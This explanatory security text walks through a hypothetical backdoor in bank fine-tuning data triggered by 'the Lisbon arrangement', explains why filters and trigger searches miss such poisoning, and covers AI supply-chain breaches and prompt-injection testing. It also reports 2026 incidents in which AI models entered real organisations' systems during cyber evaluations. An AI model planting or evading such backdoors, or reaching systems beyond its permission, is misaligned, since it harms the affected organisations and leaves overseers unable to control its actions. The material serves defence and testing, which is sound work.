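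Suppose the bank buys 50,000 invented customer letters with example replies from a supplier to fine-tune its own model. One of the supplier's freelance writers works for a fraudster. In 60 of his letters, the customer mentions "the Lisbon arrangement" and the reply agrees to waive whatever fee the customer complains about, so the data is already malicious when the supplier receives it.

| Step in the guidance | Would it catch the 60 letters? |
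|---|---|
| 1. Use reliable sources and track where data came from | Only if the writer or supplier already looks doubtful |
| 2. Check that data stays intact in storage and transport | No |
| 3. Use digital signatures for revisions | No |
| 4. Use trusted computing infrastructure | No |
| 5. Classify data and control access | No, because the writer has legitimate access |
| 6. Encrypt data | No |
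| 7. Store data securely | No |
| 8. Use privacy-preserving techniques | Unlikely |
| 9. Delete data securely | No |
| 10. Keep reassessing the risks | Only if the assessment examines the content |

The eighth step includes differential privacy, but its guarantee weakens as the number of records involved grows. With an ε of 2 for each record, the guarantee allows all 60 letters together to change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to e¹²⁰, which is no protection in practice.

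Most of the steps prevent changes to data that was good to begin with. They stop split-view attacks and tampering by intruders, but the bank needs other controls for the Lisbon letters.

### Controls on where data comes from

#### Vetting and provenance

The bank first asks the supplier who writes the letters, how it chooses its writers and who checks their work. It also asks for a provenance record that gives the author and date of each letter. If the bank finds a bad letter, it can use the record to remove everything the same person wrote, though the record won't show that a letter is malicious.

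Developers can't question the people who wrote the web text they collect. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers strip comments from pages or filter them separately, and give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Developers could also compare copies of a page from different dates and treat newly added comments as riskier. Each measure loses useful text, since a good answer to a technical question may appear in a comment.

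#### Hashes, signatures and version records

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one letter in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The supplier calculates a hash for each file when it finishes the dataset, and the bank repeats the calculation on delivery. If the hashes differ, the file has changed.

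Whoever compiles the list of addresses can stop split-view attacks by recording a hash of the content at each one. A developer who later downloads the attacker's replacement gets a different hash and discards the file. The developer also loses harmless files that have changed, such as images that a site's owner has resized.

An attacker who can replace a file may also be able to replace the list of hashes, so the supplier signs the list with a private key and the bank checks the signature with the matching public key. The attacker can't sign an altered list without the private key. The same method protects software packages and model files.

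Version records show what changed in a dataset, when, and who changed it, as well as which version each model was trained on. For data from a site like Wikipedia, a developer can defend against frontrunning by waiting a few days and using the edit history to leave out any edits that volunteers have reversed in the meantime.

None of this affects the Lisbon letters. The hashes match and the signature is valid because the bank received exactly what the freelance writer wrote.

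#### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means that no one person can both add data and approve it. A dishonest employee then needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. The reviewer still has to recognise the problem, and can rarely read everything. If she reads a random 500 of the 50,000 letters, she has a 45% chance of seeing at least one Lisbon letter. A single generous reply may not worry her. She might notice the pattern if she sees two or more, but the chance of that is about 12%.

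### Filtering for anomalies

An anomaly filter scores every example and removes the most unusual ones. A common version uses a language model to calculate perplexity, on the theory that poisoned text looks strange. It would probably catch the gibberish documents in the 2025 experiment.

A perplexity filter does much worse against fluent text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) examined backdoors hidden in training data that an attacker offers to developers who want better benchmark scores. When set to flag no more than 5% of clean examples, the filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples for one benchmark and none for two others. In all three cases, the poisoned text had lower perplexity than the clean text. A filter that flagged unusually low perplexity might have done better, but the defender would have to know in advance whether the poisoned text had higher or lower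 perplexity than clean text, and an attacker could adjust the wording to evade either filter.

Other filters look for groups of similar examples in the model's internal calculations. *GradSentry* (2026) explains that these filters have trouble when the poisoned group is much smaller than the clean one. If the number of poisoned documents is fixed, their share shrinks as the dataset grows, which makes them harder to find. *TraceGuard* (2026) argues that filtering is still worth pursuing, because an attack works only if the poisoned examples together change what the model learns. They must therefore share some pattern, which a filter can search for.

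The fixed count also raises the standard a filter has to meet. If an attacker gets 2,500 documents into a dataset and the filter removes 90% of them, the remaining 250 are still enough for a simple backdoor. Hu and colleagues argue that filters would need to catch nearly all the poisoned documents, and that prose documents like theirs contain little that a filter could detect. A filter with a 5% false alarm rate would also wrongly flag about 2,500 of the bank's 50,000 letters, which someone would have to read or throw away.

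### Searching the finished model for triggers

If poisoned data gets through, testers can look for the backdoor in the trained model, but they can't try every possible trigger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ combinations of three tokens, and testing a million a second would take about 32 years. Ordinary benchmarks don't help either. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models with 4 billion weights scored 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

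Some scanners instead rely on the fact that a model with a backdoor may have memorised some of the poisoned examples. Testers let the model generate text freely and look for suspicious passages. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. The paper's own scoring method, based on unusual differences inside the model, ranked that output second, between two strings of meaningless numbers. A tester who didn't already know about the backdoor might have dismissed all three.

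Knowing what an attacker would want makes the search easier. The bank can test the model with thousands of complaints about fees and investigate every reply that offers a waiver. But unless one of the complaints happens to mention the Lisbon arrangement, the model will pass the test.

### Retraining from a clean version

Once the bank discovers the letters, the reliable remedy is to go back to a version of the model from before the poisoned data arrived, remove the data and train again. To do this, the bank needs version records that show when the letters came in and which models used them. It can repeat its fine-tuning in a few days. A provider that finds poison in its web text may have to repeat months of training, so it has a strong reason to look for a cheaper remedy.

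Further training on clean data is cheaper, but the results vary. In one of Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, 100,000 clean examples reduced a backdoor's success almost to zero. In their experiments with Pythia, the German backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the training data. A developer who doesn't know the trigger also can't test whether the backdoor is gone.

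Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to control what the deployed model can do. Whatever the trigger, their backdoor causes harm only when the computer runs the command, and software can block unapproved commands or hold them until a person approves them. The bank's software can likewise require an employee to approve every fee waiver. A customer who mentions the Lisbon arrangement may then get a letter promising a waiver, but the fee stays on the account.

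## Ordinary breaches of AI systems: an open database, a tampered package and stolen weights

The bank could keep every poisoned letter out of its training data and still lose its customers' files to someone with a stolen password. Such break-ins don't depend on anything a model has learned, and security departments have had controls against them for decades. AI mostly changes what the intruder finds and what the owner can do afterwards.

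### An open database at DeepSeek

In January 2025, as its R1 model was making DeepSeek famous, researchers at the cloud-security firm Wiz checked which of DeepSeek's computers anyone could reach from the internet. They found about 30 web addresses, most of them harmless, such as the chatbot's page and the documentation for programmers. They then tried ports (numbered channels into a computer) other than the two that websites normally use, and within minutes found a database that required no password.

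The database accepted commands typed into a web page. One command listed its tables, and one table held more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January. The entries included users' chats in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Anyone who found the page had full control of the database and, depending on its settings, might also have been able to copy passwords and other files from the server. The researchers didn't try that. They told DeepSeek, which promptly closed the database to outsiders. Wiz does not establish whether anyone else had accessed the database before the researchers, and the date of the oldest entry doesn't show how long it had been exposed.

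A password would have prevented this, and so would a firewall rule that blocked outside connections. Companies forget which databases they have, so they also need to scan their own addresses from outside, as the researchers did.

An ordinary website's log might record that Mrs Okafor opened the mortgage page at 10:14, while a chatbot's log can record everything she typed about her debts. The bank needs these logs to detect failed prompt injections or someone copying a model, so a control against attacks on the model also creates data worth stealing. The bank could keep the full text for 30 days and after that only the time, the customer number and the length of each question. Investigators who discovered an older attack would then have less evidence.

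### A tampered package: LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a free program that lets other software send requests to more than 100 language models in one format. Developers install it 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, Python's public package registry. On 24 March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP uploaded two malicious versions.

TeamPCP reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran automatically on their code. Trivy's owner, Aqua, had been breached earlier and had taken several days to replace its keys. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes Aqua as saying that the attacker could have used a still-valid key to steal the new ones. TeamPCP then tampered with Trivy, apparently used it to steal LiteLLM's publishing credentials, and uploaded its own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI.

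The malware collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise*, the second version ran whenever any Python program started, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM. A researcher at the company FutureSearch raised the alarm after the malware severely disrupted his computer.

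LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads of those versions. PyPI's time is more plausible because, at the usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, there would have been only about 68,000 installs of all versions combined in 40 minutes.

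In August two security firms each estimated that the attackers had stolen credentials from about 2,500 organisations. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* names Cisco, Samsung and the London Stock Exchange Group among them, and reports that some of the stolen keys still worked nearly five months later. One of the firms also counted 434,000 compromised build systems, more than three times the number of downloads. Several systems may have used the same download, or the count may include the group's other attacks.

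One victim was Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor confirmed the breach but did not answer questions about an extortion group's claim to have taken up to four terabytes of data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor because of the breach, which may have exposed how several AI companies train their models. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) describes at least seven lawsuits alleging that the breach also exposed contractors' recorded job interviews and facial biometric data. Mercor disputes the claims.

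#### The second attack

LiteLLM's developers rebuilt their release process after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes signed releases and a rule that only one account, tied to a laptop in the office, could publish them. An attacker still released another malicious version on 21 October.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces this attack to May, when someone mistakenly put the master key for an internal tool in a public code repository. The developers soon noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the tool and found an access token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub account. The tool only needed permission to propose code changes, but the token gave full control of all the company's code.

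With that token, the attacker stole similar tokens from two engineers. He then made the release system fetch its code from a fake repository whose name differed from the real one's by a hyphen. The developers had relaxed the laptop rule earlier that week so that any two engineers could publish fixes. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Wang points out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule himself.

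The malicious version stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The two attacks provide a way to compare the usual controls.

| Control | Attack in March | Attack in October |
|---|---|---|
| Lock file made before the attack | Protects the user | Protects the user |
| Three-day wait before installing a new version | Protects the user | Protects the user |
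| Short-lived publishing tokens | Would probably have blocked the upload | In use, but the attacker controlled the release system |
| Signed releases | Would have helped users who checked | No help, because the release system signed the malware |
| Revoking exposed keys at once | Would probably have stopped the attack at Trivy | Would have kept the attacker out of the internal tool |

A lock file records the exact version and hash of every package a program uses, so a new installation fetches the same files as the last one. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs had no such restriction and took the newest version. Waiting before installing a new release gives others time to find malware, but it relies on somebody else examining the package first. In March, a researcher did so after the malware infected their computer, though security firms also scan new uploads. Lock files and waiting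 periods can both delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises developers to scan for known flaws as well.

AI changes this case mainly by making the keys more valuable. A program like LiteLLM may hold keys for several AI providers, and a thief can use or resell the computing they give access to while the owner gets the bill. Security researchers call this LLMjacking. Help Net Security reports that about four and a half hours after the October malware had sent out victims' data, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon keys to see whether they gave access to AI models. A spending cap like the one that protects the bank from resource exhaustion would also limit this loss.

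### Model files that run code

Some model files contain a program as well as weights. People expect a software package to run code, but they may not expect it of a model file because weights are only numbers.

Python programmers often save data in a format called pickle. A pickle file lists instructions for rebuilding an object, such as "make a list", "add this number" and "call this function with these values", and the computer carries them out in order when it loads the file. An attacker can add an instruction that calls the function for running system commands. If the file contains an AI model, loading it could install a credential stealer before an engineer even uses the model. The model may work perfectly afterwards, so the engineer would have no reason to suspect it.

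PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build models, has long saved them in this format. Since early 2025, it has by default allowed only a restricted set of instructions when loading a file. However, in April 2025 its developers disclosed a way around the restricted mode in older versions.

Safetensors, a format from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, stores weights without any instructions. The file begins with a table that gives the name, shape, number type and position of each block of weights, and the rest is numbers. If the table lists a block of 4,096 × 4,096 weights at two bytes each, the block must be exactly 33,554,432 bytes, which the loader copies into memory. The loader never calls a function named in the file. However, a model with unusual parts still needs separate code to run it, and the user has to check or trust that code.

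A signature would reveal that someone had altered a pickle file on a download site, but it can't show that the signer's own release system was secure, as LiteLLM's users learned in October. A signed safetensors file can also contain a backdoor from poisoned training data.

### Stolen weights

An intruder who can run code on the right computer may also be able to copy the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) examines how to prevent this, drawing on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them from leading AI companies. It identifies 38 attack vectors in nine categories. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*, the first two categories are running unauthorised code and compromising existing credentials. The attacks on LiteLLM's users involved both.

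A thief who takes a model's weights avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4. RAND cites an estimate that running the trained model costs less than $5 per million tokens. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

The conventional control is to limit who can read the weights file and how fast it can leave the network. Most employees need only the model's answers, so the company can give them an interface that returns answers but not weights. Large files also take longer to steal. If the weights take up two terabytes, copying them out takes about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second, but about six months if the company limits outgoing traffic to one megabit per second. The lower rate still allows roughly 30,000 tokens of text per second, so the model can keep answering customers. However, researchers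 who retrain the model need fuller access, and a traffic limit doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

AI changes these breaches because the owner can't revoke a stolen model. LiteLLM's leaked master key worked in October only because nobody had cancelled it. Stolen weights keep working on the thief's own computers, without the owner's rate limits, monitoring or output filters, and the thief can fine-tune the model to weaken its refusals. Unlike stolen letters, which also can't be recalled, a stolen model can keep doing new work for whoever has it. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The cases involved a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

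#### Five security levels

RAND's researchers set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it would probably stop:

| Security level | Attackers it would probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Those organisations' highest-priority operations |

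Defining each security level by the attacker it is meant to stop makes it easier for a government and a company to discuss whether a model has enough protection. Without a shared scale, a company can truthfully list dozens of controls and never say whether they would stop a foreign intelligence service. But the ratings behind the levels are averages of experts' estimates of how feasible each attack was, and the experts sometimes disagreed strongly.

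It is unclear which levels developers meet. According to a later RAND report, which extends the scheme to algorithmic insights (discoveries about how to build and train models), the measures at the lower levels resemble practices that most leading developers "might already be implementing". This is a cautious guess, and it doesn't cover SL4 or SL5. Companies also have good reasons not to publish the details of their defences, so outsiders have to judge those defences partly by what happens when someone attacks them.

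In May 2026, malware in a set of web-programming packages reached two OpenAI employees' computers and took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories, according to The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026). OpenAI found no sign that the attackers had compromised user data, production systems or intellectual property. The repositories also held the certificates that identify its apps as genuine, so OpenAI replaced the certificates and required Mac users to update. By OpenAI's account, it contained a criminal attack that was not aimed specifically at its model weights. This is some evidence about its security, but it doesn't show how OpenAI would fare against a state that spent a year trying to steal the weights.

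### How often do attackers use AI-specific methods?

Some security specialists argue that attackers seldom need adversarial machine learning because ordinary routes are easier. Wiz drew this lesson from DeepSeek's database, writing that while much of the attention goes to futuristic threats, "the real dangers often come from basic risks". Wiz sells tools that find such risks, but PYMNTS, a business news site, also argued in April 2026 that few of the year's high-profile incidents could be called AI attacks. RAND's method lends this view some support. RAND looked for evidence of real-world use for every attack vector, but it included several AI-specific ones because most of the experts who commented thought them "nascent but likely".

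Those who disagree can point to attacks already in use. Companies have hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, and Anthropic attributed more than 151 million distillation exchanges to Alibaba alone in three months of 2026.

Public incident counts can't settle this, because they usually don't classify incidents by method. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that collects news reports about AI incidents. Its entry *DeepSeek AI Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Information* (2025) labels the open database an "AI Incident" because it involved an AI system and harmed users. Another entry, *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), covers the March attack. Counting such entries as attacks on models would greatly overstate the number of those attacks, since neither the attacker nor the researcher had to exploit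 anything a model had learned.

The known cases of 2025 and 2026 mostly support the first view when the target is data or credentials. DeepSeek, LiteLLM, Mercor and OpenAI all had trouble with open databases, stolen keys or tampered packages, while there is no evidence that anyone used EchoLeak against a customer. Attackers who wanted a model's abilities instead used distillation, an AI-specific method. Distillation needs only accounts, whereas stealing weights means breaking into some of a company's best-guarded computers. The attackers still used false identities and stolen payment details to get the accounts. In both kinds of case, attackers seem to choose the easiest route to what they want.

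These records are incomplete in ways that probably favour the first view. A malicious package leaves a file that researchers can examine and a download count that PyPI can publish. A successful prompt injection may leave only an odd conversation in one provider's logs, and membership inference looks like ordinary use of the model. Data poisoning may cause no visible harm until someone uses the trigger.

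Skilled conventional attacks are under-reported too. RAND included a few advanced methods because several experts said states had used them, although there was no public evidence of this. If a state had copied a company's weights, the company might not know.

Investigators may also misclassify some attacks. The credentials stolen in March included cloud keys, some of which could open a store of training data. If someone used one to add 250 documents, investigators would record the stolen key as an ordinary breach and might never find the documents.

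## Testing AI systems for security: the evaluation incidents of 2026

The bank can attack its own systems to find weaknesses before an investigator does. For ordinary software, companies usually hire penetration testers, who try to break in with the owner's permission. If a tester finds a web form that gives him the customer database, he writes down the steps. A programmer then corrects the code and follows the same steps to confirm that they no longer work.

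A bank's AI assistant is harder to penetration-test than conventional software. A letter with a hidden instruction might mislead the model once and fail the next 99 times, and there is no faulty line of code to correct afterwards. A security test of an AI system therefore starts from a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want and which parts of the system they can reach. For each threat, the testers assemble a set of attacks, try each one many times, and score the results by a rule fixed beforehand. They repeat the test when the model, the prompt or the data changes. Good penetration testers also think about likely attackers, but they can often do without the repetition and the scoring rule because the attacks they find either work or don't.

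OWASP's *AI security testing*, a chapter of the AI Exchange, recommends this kind of test alongside two older ones. Penetration testing covers the servers, passwords and web pages around the model. Performance validation runs the model on inputs with known correct answers, and may reveal that poisoned data has permanently changed its behaviour. The bank needs all three, because even if its assistant ignored every malicious letter, the assistant's logs could still be exposed in an open database, as DeepSeek's were.

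### The OWASP AI Testing Guide

OWASP (2025) published version 1 of its *AI Testing Guide* on 26 November 2025. According to the security website Hacker Noob Tips, the guide contains 32 tests in four layers, and for each one the tester defines the objective, runs the test, interprets the response and recommends a remedy. The bank rents the model for its assistant, so it can run some of these tests itself but has to ask the provider about others.

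| Layer | Tests in the guide | Examples the bank can run | Examples for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 14 | Indirect prompt injection, sensitive data leaks | Model extraction |
| Model | 7 | Robustness to new data | Poisoned training sets, membership inference |
| Infrastructure | 6 | Supply-chain tampering, resource exhaustion | Theft of the model during development |
| Data | 5 | Leaks of data while the system runs | Exposure of training data |

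About a third of the 32 tests don't involve an attacker. They check for problems such as biased content, invented facts and answers that nobody can explain. OWASP includes them because it considers trustworthiness, not only security, the real objective. An invented telephone number can hurt a customer as much as one a fraudster planted. But the bank's security manager would learn little from a score of 28 out of 32 without knowing which four tests the assistant failed.

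The bank also needs its own risk assessment, which the guide can't replace. In *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, Srivastava, a writer for the testing company SecureLayer7, advises organisations to choose tests that suit each system's design, data and abilities. If they can't test everything at once, Srivastava advises starting with systems that handle sensitive data or can trigger real transactions.

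### A worked test: the fraudster's letter

The guide's test for indirect prompt injection covers the fraudster's letter described in the bank's risk assessment. The AI Exchange divides such a test into nine steps, from collecting attacks to rerunning them.

The testers begin with the threat model. The fraudster can post a letter to any customer's file, but can't read the system prompt or the bank's logs. The testers should assume that he can still test letters before he targets other customers, because he could open an account, post letters to his own file and ask the assistant about them.

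Next, the testers collect attacks from public repositories and testing tools. They set aside any that the bank would allow to succeed, such as one that makes the assistant write in rhyme, and adapt the rest to banking. For example, a letter might tell the assistant to give the customer a new telephone number for the fraud department. The testers invent a number that appears nowhere else, so a program can check each answer for it. OWASP recommends pairing every attack with a detection method like this, but some harmful answers contain no fixed pattern, so a person or another model has to judge them.

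The letters then go through the bank's real scanner and document store. Pasting the instruction straight into the model's input would be quicker, but it would skip the controls the bank wants to test. It would also hide where an attack failed. Suppose the testers send 1,000 letters with these results:

| Stage | Malicious letters still in play |
|---|---|
| Posted | 1,000 |
| Passed the scan | 100 |
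| Retrieved for a customer's question | 60 |
| Obeyed by the model | 3 |
| Missed by the output checks | 1 |

The fraudster's overall success rate is 0.1%, but most of the protection comes from the scan. If he learns to write letters that always pass it, his success rate rises to about 1%, even though the model and the output checks work as well as before. The bank could not have predicted this from the overall rate alone.

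The testers also check some controls without the model. They query the document store directly as different customers and check which documents it returns. By OWASP's standard, a search that returns another customer's letter fails the test even if the model doesn't use it, because the data has already gone where it shouldn't. To test the rule on fee waivers, they can send a waiver request straight to the accounts software. If only a sentence in the system prompt prevents the waiver, the software will grant it. They should also delete a letter and check that the assistant can no longer find it, since the search index may have kept a copy.

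Longer conversations need separate tests. OWASP warns that a system which resists an attack in a single message may fail after several, as the attacker gradually changes the subject. The bank can't test every document source and every length of conversation, so its report should list what the testers left out. Otherwise a manager may assume the system passed tests that were never run.

#### Planted records

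To test whether a model has memorised its training data, the guide advises putting unique secret tokens, known as canaries, into the data and looking for them in the model's output, according to Practical DevSecOps, a training company. If the bank fine-tunes its own model, it could add 100 invented twelve-digit account numbers to the letters. A random twelve-digit number would have a one in ten billion chance of matching one of them, so the testers wouldn't need the thresholds that researchers use to tell memorised text from predictable text.

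If no canary appears, the result is less informative, because a canary that occurs once in the data is weak evidence about a real account number that occurs ten times. The bank should therefore repeat some of its canaries. It also has to choose numbers that it will never issue, because the canaries may stay in the model's weights.

### How many tries are enough

Suppose one of the letters works 1% of the time. If p is the success rate and n is the number of independent tries, the probability of at least one success is:

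probability = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 100, the chance that the letter works at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A tester who tries it only once will almost certainly see it fail, and a tester who tries it 100 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it work.

Testers can also use the formula to interpret a run with no successes. Zero successes in 300 tries doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. The usual approach is to find the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

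(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

The upper 95% bound on the success rate is about 1% here, because any higher rate would probably have produced at least one success. When the number of tries is large, the bound is roughly three divided by that number.

| Tries without a success | Upper 95% bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A rate of 1% may still be too high. In the earlier bank example, twenty fraudulent letters a year got past the scan. If each had a 1% chance of misleading the model, there would be an 18% chance of at least one doing so within a year.

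The bound also assumes that the tries are independent, and in practice they often aren't. If the testers send 30 different letters ten times each, they have made 300 tries, but some letters may work nearly every time and others never. In the extreme case, where each letter either always works or never does, the repeats add no information, so the test counts as only 30 tries and the bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. Testers need many different attacks to help them find one they hadn't thought of, and many repeats of each to help them find one that works only occasionally.

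It takes even more tries to show that a change has helped. Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time, and the bank rewrites its system prompt to try to halve that rate. In 300 tries of each version, it would expect six successful attacks before the change and three after, a difference that could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 2,300 tries of each version. OWASP asks testers of agents to report how often they could reproduce each finding instead of a single pass or fail, which at least lets readers see how much evidence there is.

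### Deciding what counts as failure

Under the AI Exchange's rule, a system fails if the harm from an attack is too severe to accept, given how likely someone is to try it. Testers should assume that attackers know every published attack. The bank has to turn the rule into thresholds before it sees any results, or it may be tempted to set them just above whatever attack success rate it finds.

The bank might set two thresholds. If the assistant ever shows a customer someone else's file, the system fails the test, because ordinary software is supposed to make that impossible. For letters that make the assistant give a false answer about a fee, the bank could allow a success rate with an upper bound of 1%, since the fee stays on the account until an employee waives it. OWASP warns against dismissing a result with severe consequences just because testers seldom saw it.

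When an attack succeeds but sets off an alert, the bank can count the alert in its favour only if someone can respond in time. An employee who responds in ten minutes may stop a fraudulent payment awaiting approval, but is too late to stop a customer from reading a false telephone number that appeared on her screen within five seconds.

Scoring errors also affect the results. If the bank uses another model as a judge and that model misses one successful attack in five, 300 tries with no detected successes support an upper bound of about 1.2% on the attack success rate, not 1%. If the judge also marks 1% of harmless answers as successful attacks, someone will have to read about three false alarms in every 300 answers. Testers can estimate both error rates by reading a sample of the answers themselves.

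The bank also has to test the assistant on ordinary questions. An assistant that refused to discuss any letter would pass every injection test but could not help Mrs Okafor with hers. OWASP calls this positive testing and recommends checking at the same time how often the filters block harmless inputs.

### Testing against attackers who adapt

Defences that pass a fixed set of test attacks have often failed against attackers who adapt to the defence. A test should therefore let the attacker see the result, change the attack and try again. The test report should state how much time and money the attacker had. The bank could also keep some attacks secret from the staff who adjust its filters, so that they don't tune the filters to the test.

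Many testing tools can automatically vary an attack by using synonyms, changing the formatting or encoding the text. OWASP gives the results of these variations little weight when estimating risk. A system that resists the simple version of an attack but fails against a variation can stop people who are only playing around, but it offers little protection against a fraudster, who can download the same tools as the testers. The tools also rely mostly on published attacks, so they won't show how the system responds to a new one.

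In red teaming, people or programs attack a system with permission. This can go further than an automated test because a human tester may pursue one goal by several routes. The approach in OWASP's separate guide to red teaming generative AI (2025) combines threat models, scenarios and automated tools with human expertise. A red team that wanted the bank to waive a fee might start with the model. If that failed, it could test the employee who approves waivers by sending her fifty harmless requests before the fraudulent one, or by marking the fraudulent one urgent. The AI Exchange includes such tests of human approval. Red teaming takes longer and costs more than an automated test, and its results are hard to repeat exactly, so the bank would probably use it before launch and after major changes, and run the automated test more often.

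#### How much should the tester know?

For evasion attacks, the AI Exchange lets testers skip the white-box search, which uses the model's weights, if a real attacker is very unlikely to obtain them. In its example, a model estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The tester skips the white-box search and finds nothing serious by querying the model directly. But a database of horses with known ages is available, and the likely attacker is an expert with several days to spare, so the tester trains a substitute model on the database and attacks that. One of the resulting images also fools the original model and would cause unacceptable harm, so the system fails the test.

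A white-box search of the bank's cheque model would be easy to run because the bank already has the weights. It is the strictest test available, but it can find attacks that nobody could carry out. A forger has to print the cheque, and a printer may blur a change of one hundredth in a pixel's brightness. The bank could run the white-box search first, then print and scan the altered cheques to see which attacks still work. OWASP recommends a similar check when testers are unsure whether an attack is feasible.

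### When to test again

A test result applies only to the system as tested. Srivastava lists changes that can introduce new risks: a different model, new training or retrieved data, a new system prompt, new tools, and changes to the security controls or configuration. He also suggests retesting regularly, such as every quarter, even if the system hasn't changed, because new attacks keep appearing. After a fix, testers should rerun the original attack and then try related ones, in case the fix blocked only the exact wording they used.

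The bank controls its own prompt and software but not the provider's model. If the provider replaces the model, the bank's test results are for a system that no longer exists. The bank can ask for a version of the model that won't change and for advance notice of its withdrawal, then rerun its tests on the replacement before switching.

Retesting everything can be practical if most of the work is automatic. Forty attacks with 300 tries each make 12,000 requests. At ten seconds per request, the test takes about 33 hours if the bank runs them one at a time, or under two hours if it runs twenty at a time. Letters arrive every day, so the bank can't run the full test each time its data changes. It could run a small set of attacks every night and the full set after a change to the model, the prompt or the way it processes letters.

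### The incidents disclosed in July 2026

AI companies also test what a model could do if someone used it for hacking. In a capture-the-flag exercise, testers give the model a fictional scenario and ask it to retrieve secret information from another machine on a test network. The bank tests its assistant with the filters on because it wants to know how well the whole system resists attack, but a developer running a capture-the-flag exercise wants to measure the model's full ability. The developer therefore often switches off the filters and monitoring that protect its public service, and the test environment has to prevent the harm those safeguards would have stopped.

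On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that this arrangement had failed. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during such exercises, the earliest in April. In *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, Nolan (2026) notes that Anthropic was the second major AI company to make such a disclosure that month. On 21 July OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and accessed Hugging Face's systems.

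#### What was wrong with the environment

Anthropic ran the exercises with Irregular, an outside company that supplied the test environment. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but the machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew. The instructions set no limits on where a model could look for the secret information. In one scenario, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website.

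OpenAI's environment was meant to be sealed, but it contained a software flaw that nobody had known about. Checking the connections before the test would probably have revealed Anthropic's problem, but might have missed this flaw.

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (alignment is how well a model's behaviour fits its developers' intentions), because the models had false information about their surroundings. It also acknowledges that the three models involved responded differently to signs that a target was real, and that some of their behaviour was less than ideal. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are too few to show whether newer models respond better. Whether the failure was operational or one of alignment, a test environment must contain the model even if the model misjudges where it is.

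#### How Anthropic found out

Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. It examined 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and found that six, or about one in 23,500, had led to unauthorised access.

A reviewer who read 300 of those runs at random would have had a 1.3% chance of finding any of the six, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. The figure of one in 23,500 doesn't measure how likely a model is to enter a real system when it has a working connection, because the runs covered different exercises and Anthropic does not report how many had one.

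The organisations gave no warning, and the two that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed the activity. Anthropic might have taken longer to look without OpenAI's disclosure, which is an argument for companies to publish such incidents promptly. Anthropic encouraged other AI companies to carry out similar reviews.

#### Who was told, and what changed

Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July, three days after it had identified the incidents, and was still trying to reach the third organisation when it published its account. It also notified PyPI, the public package registry, which was involved in one incident. An organisation would want to be told of an intrusion on the day it was identified, though three days is short compared with the months that had passed since April.

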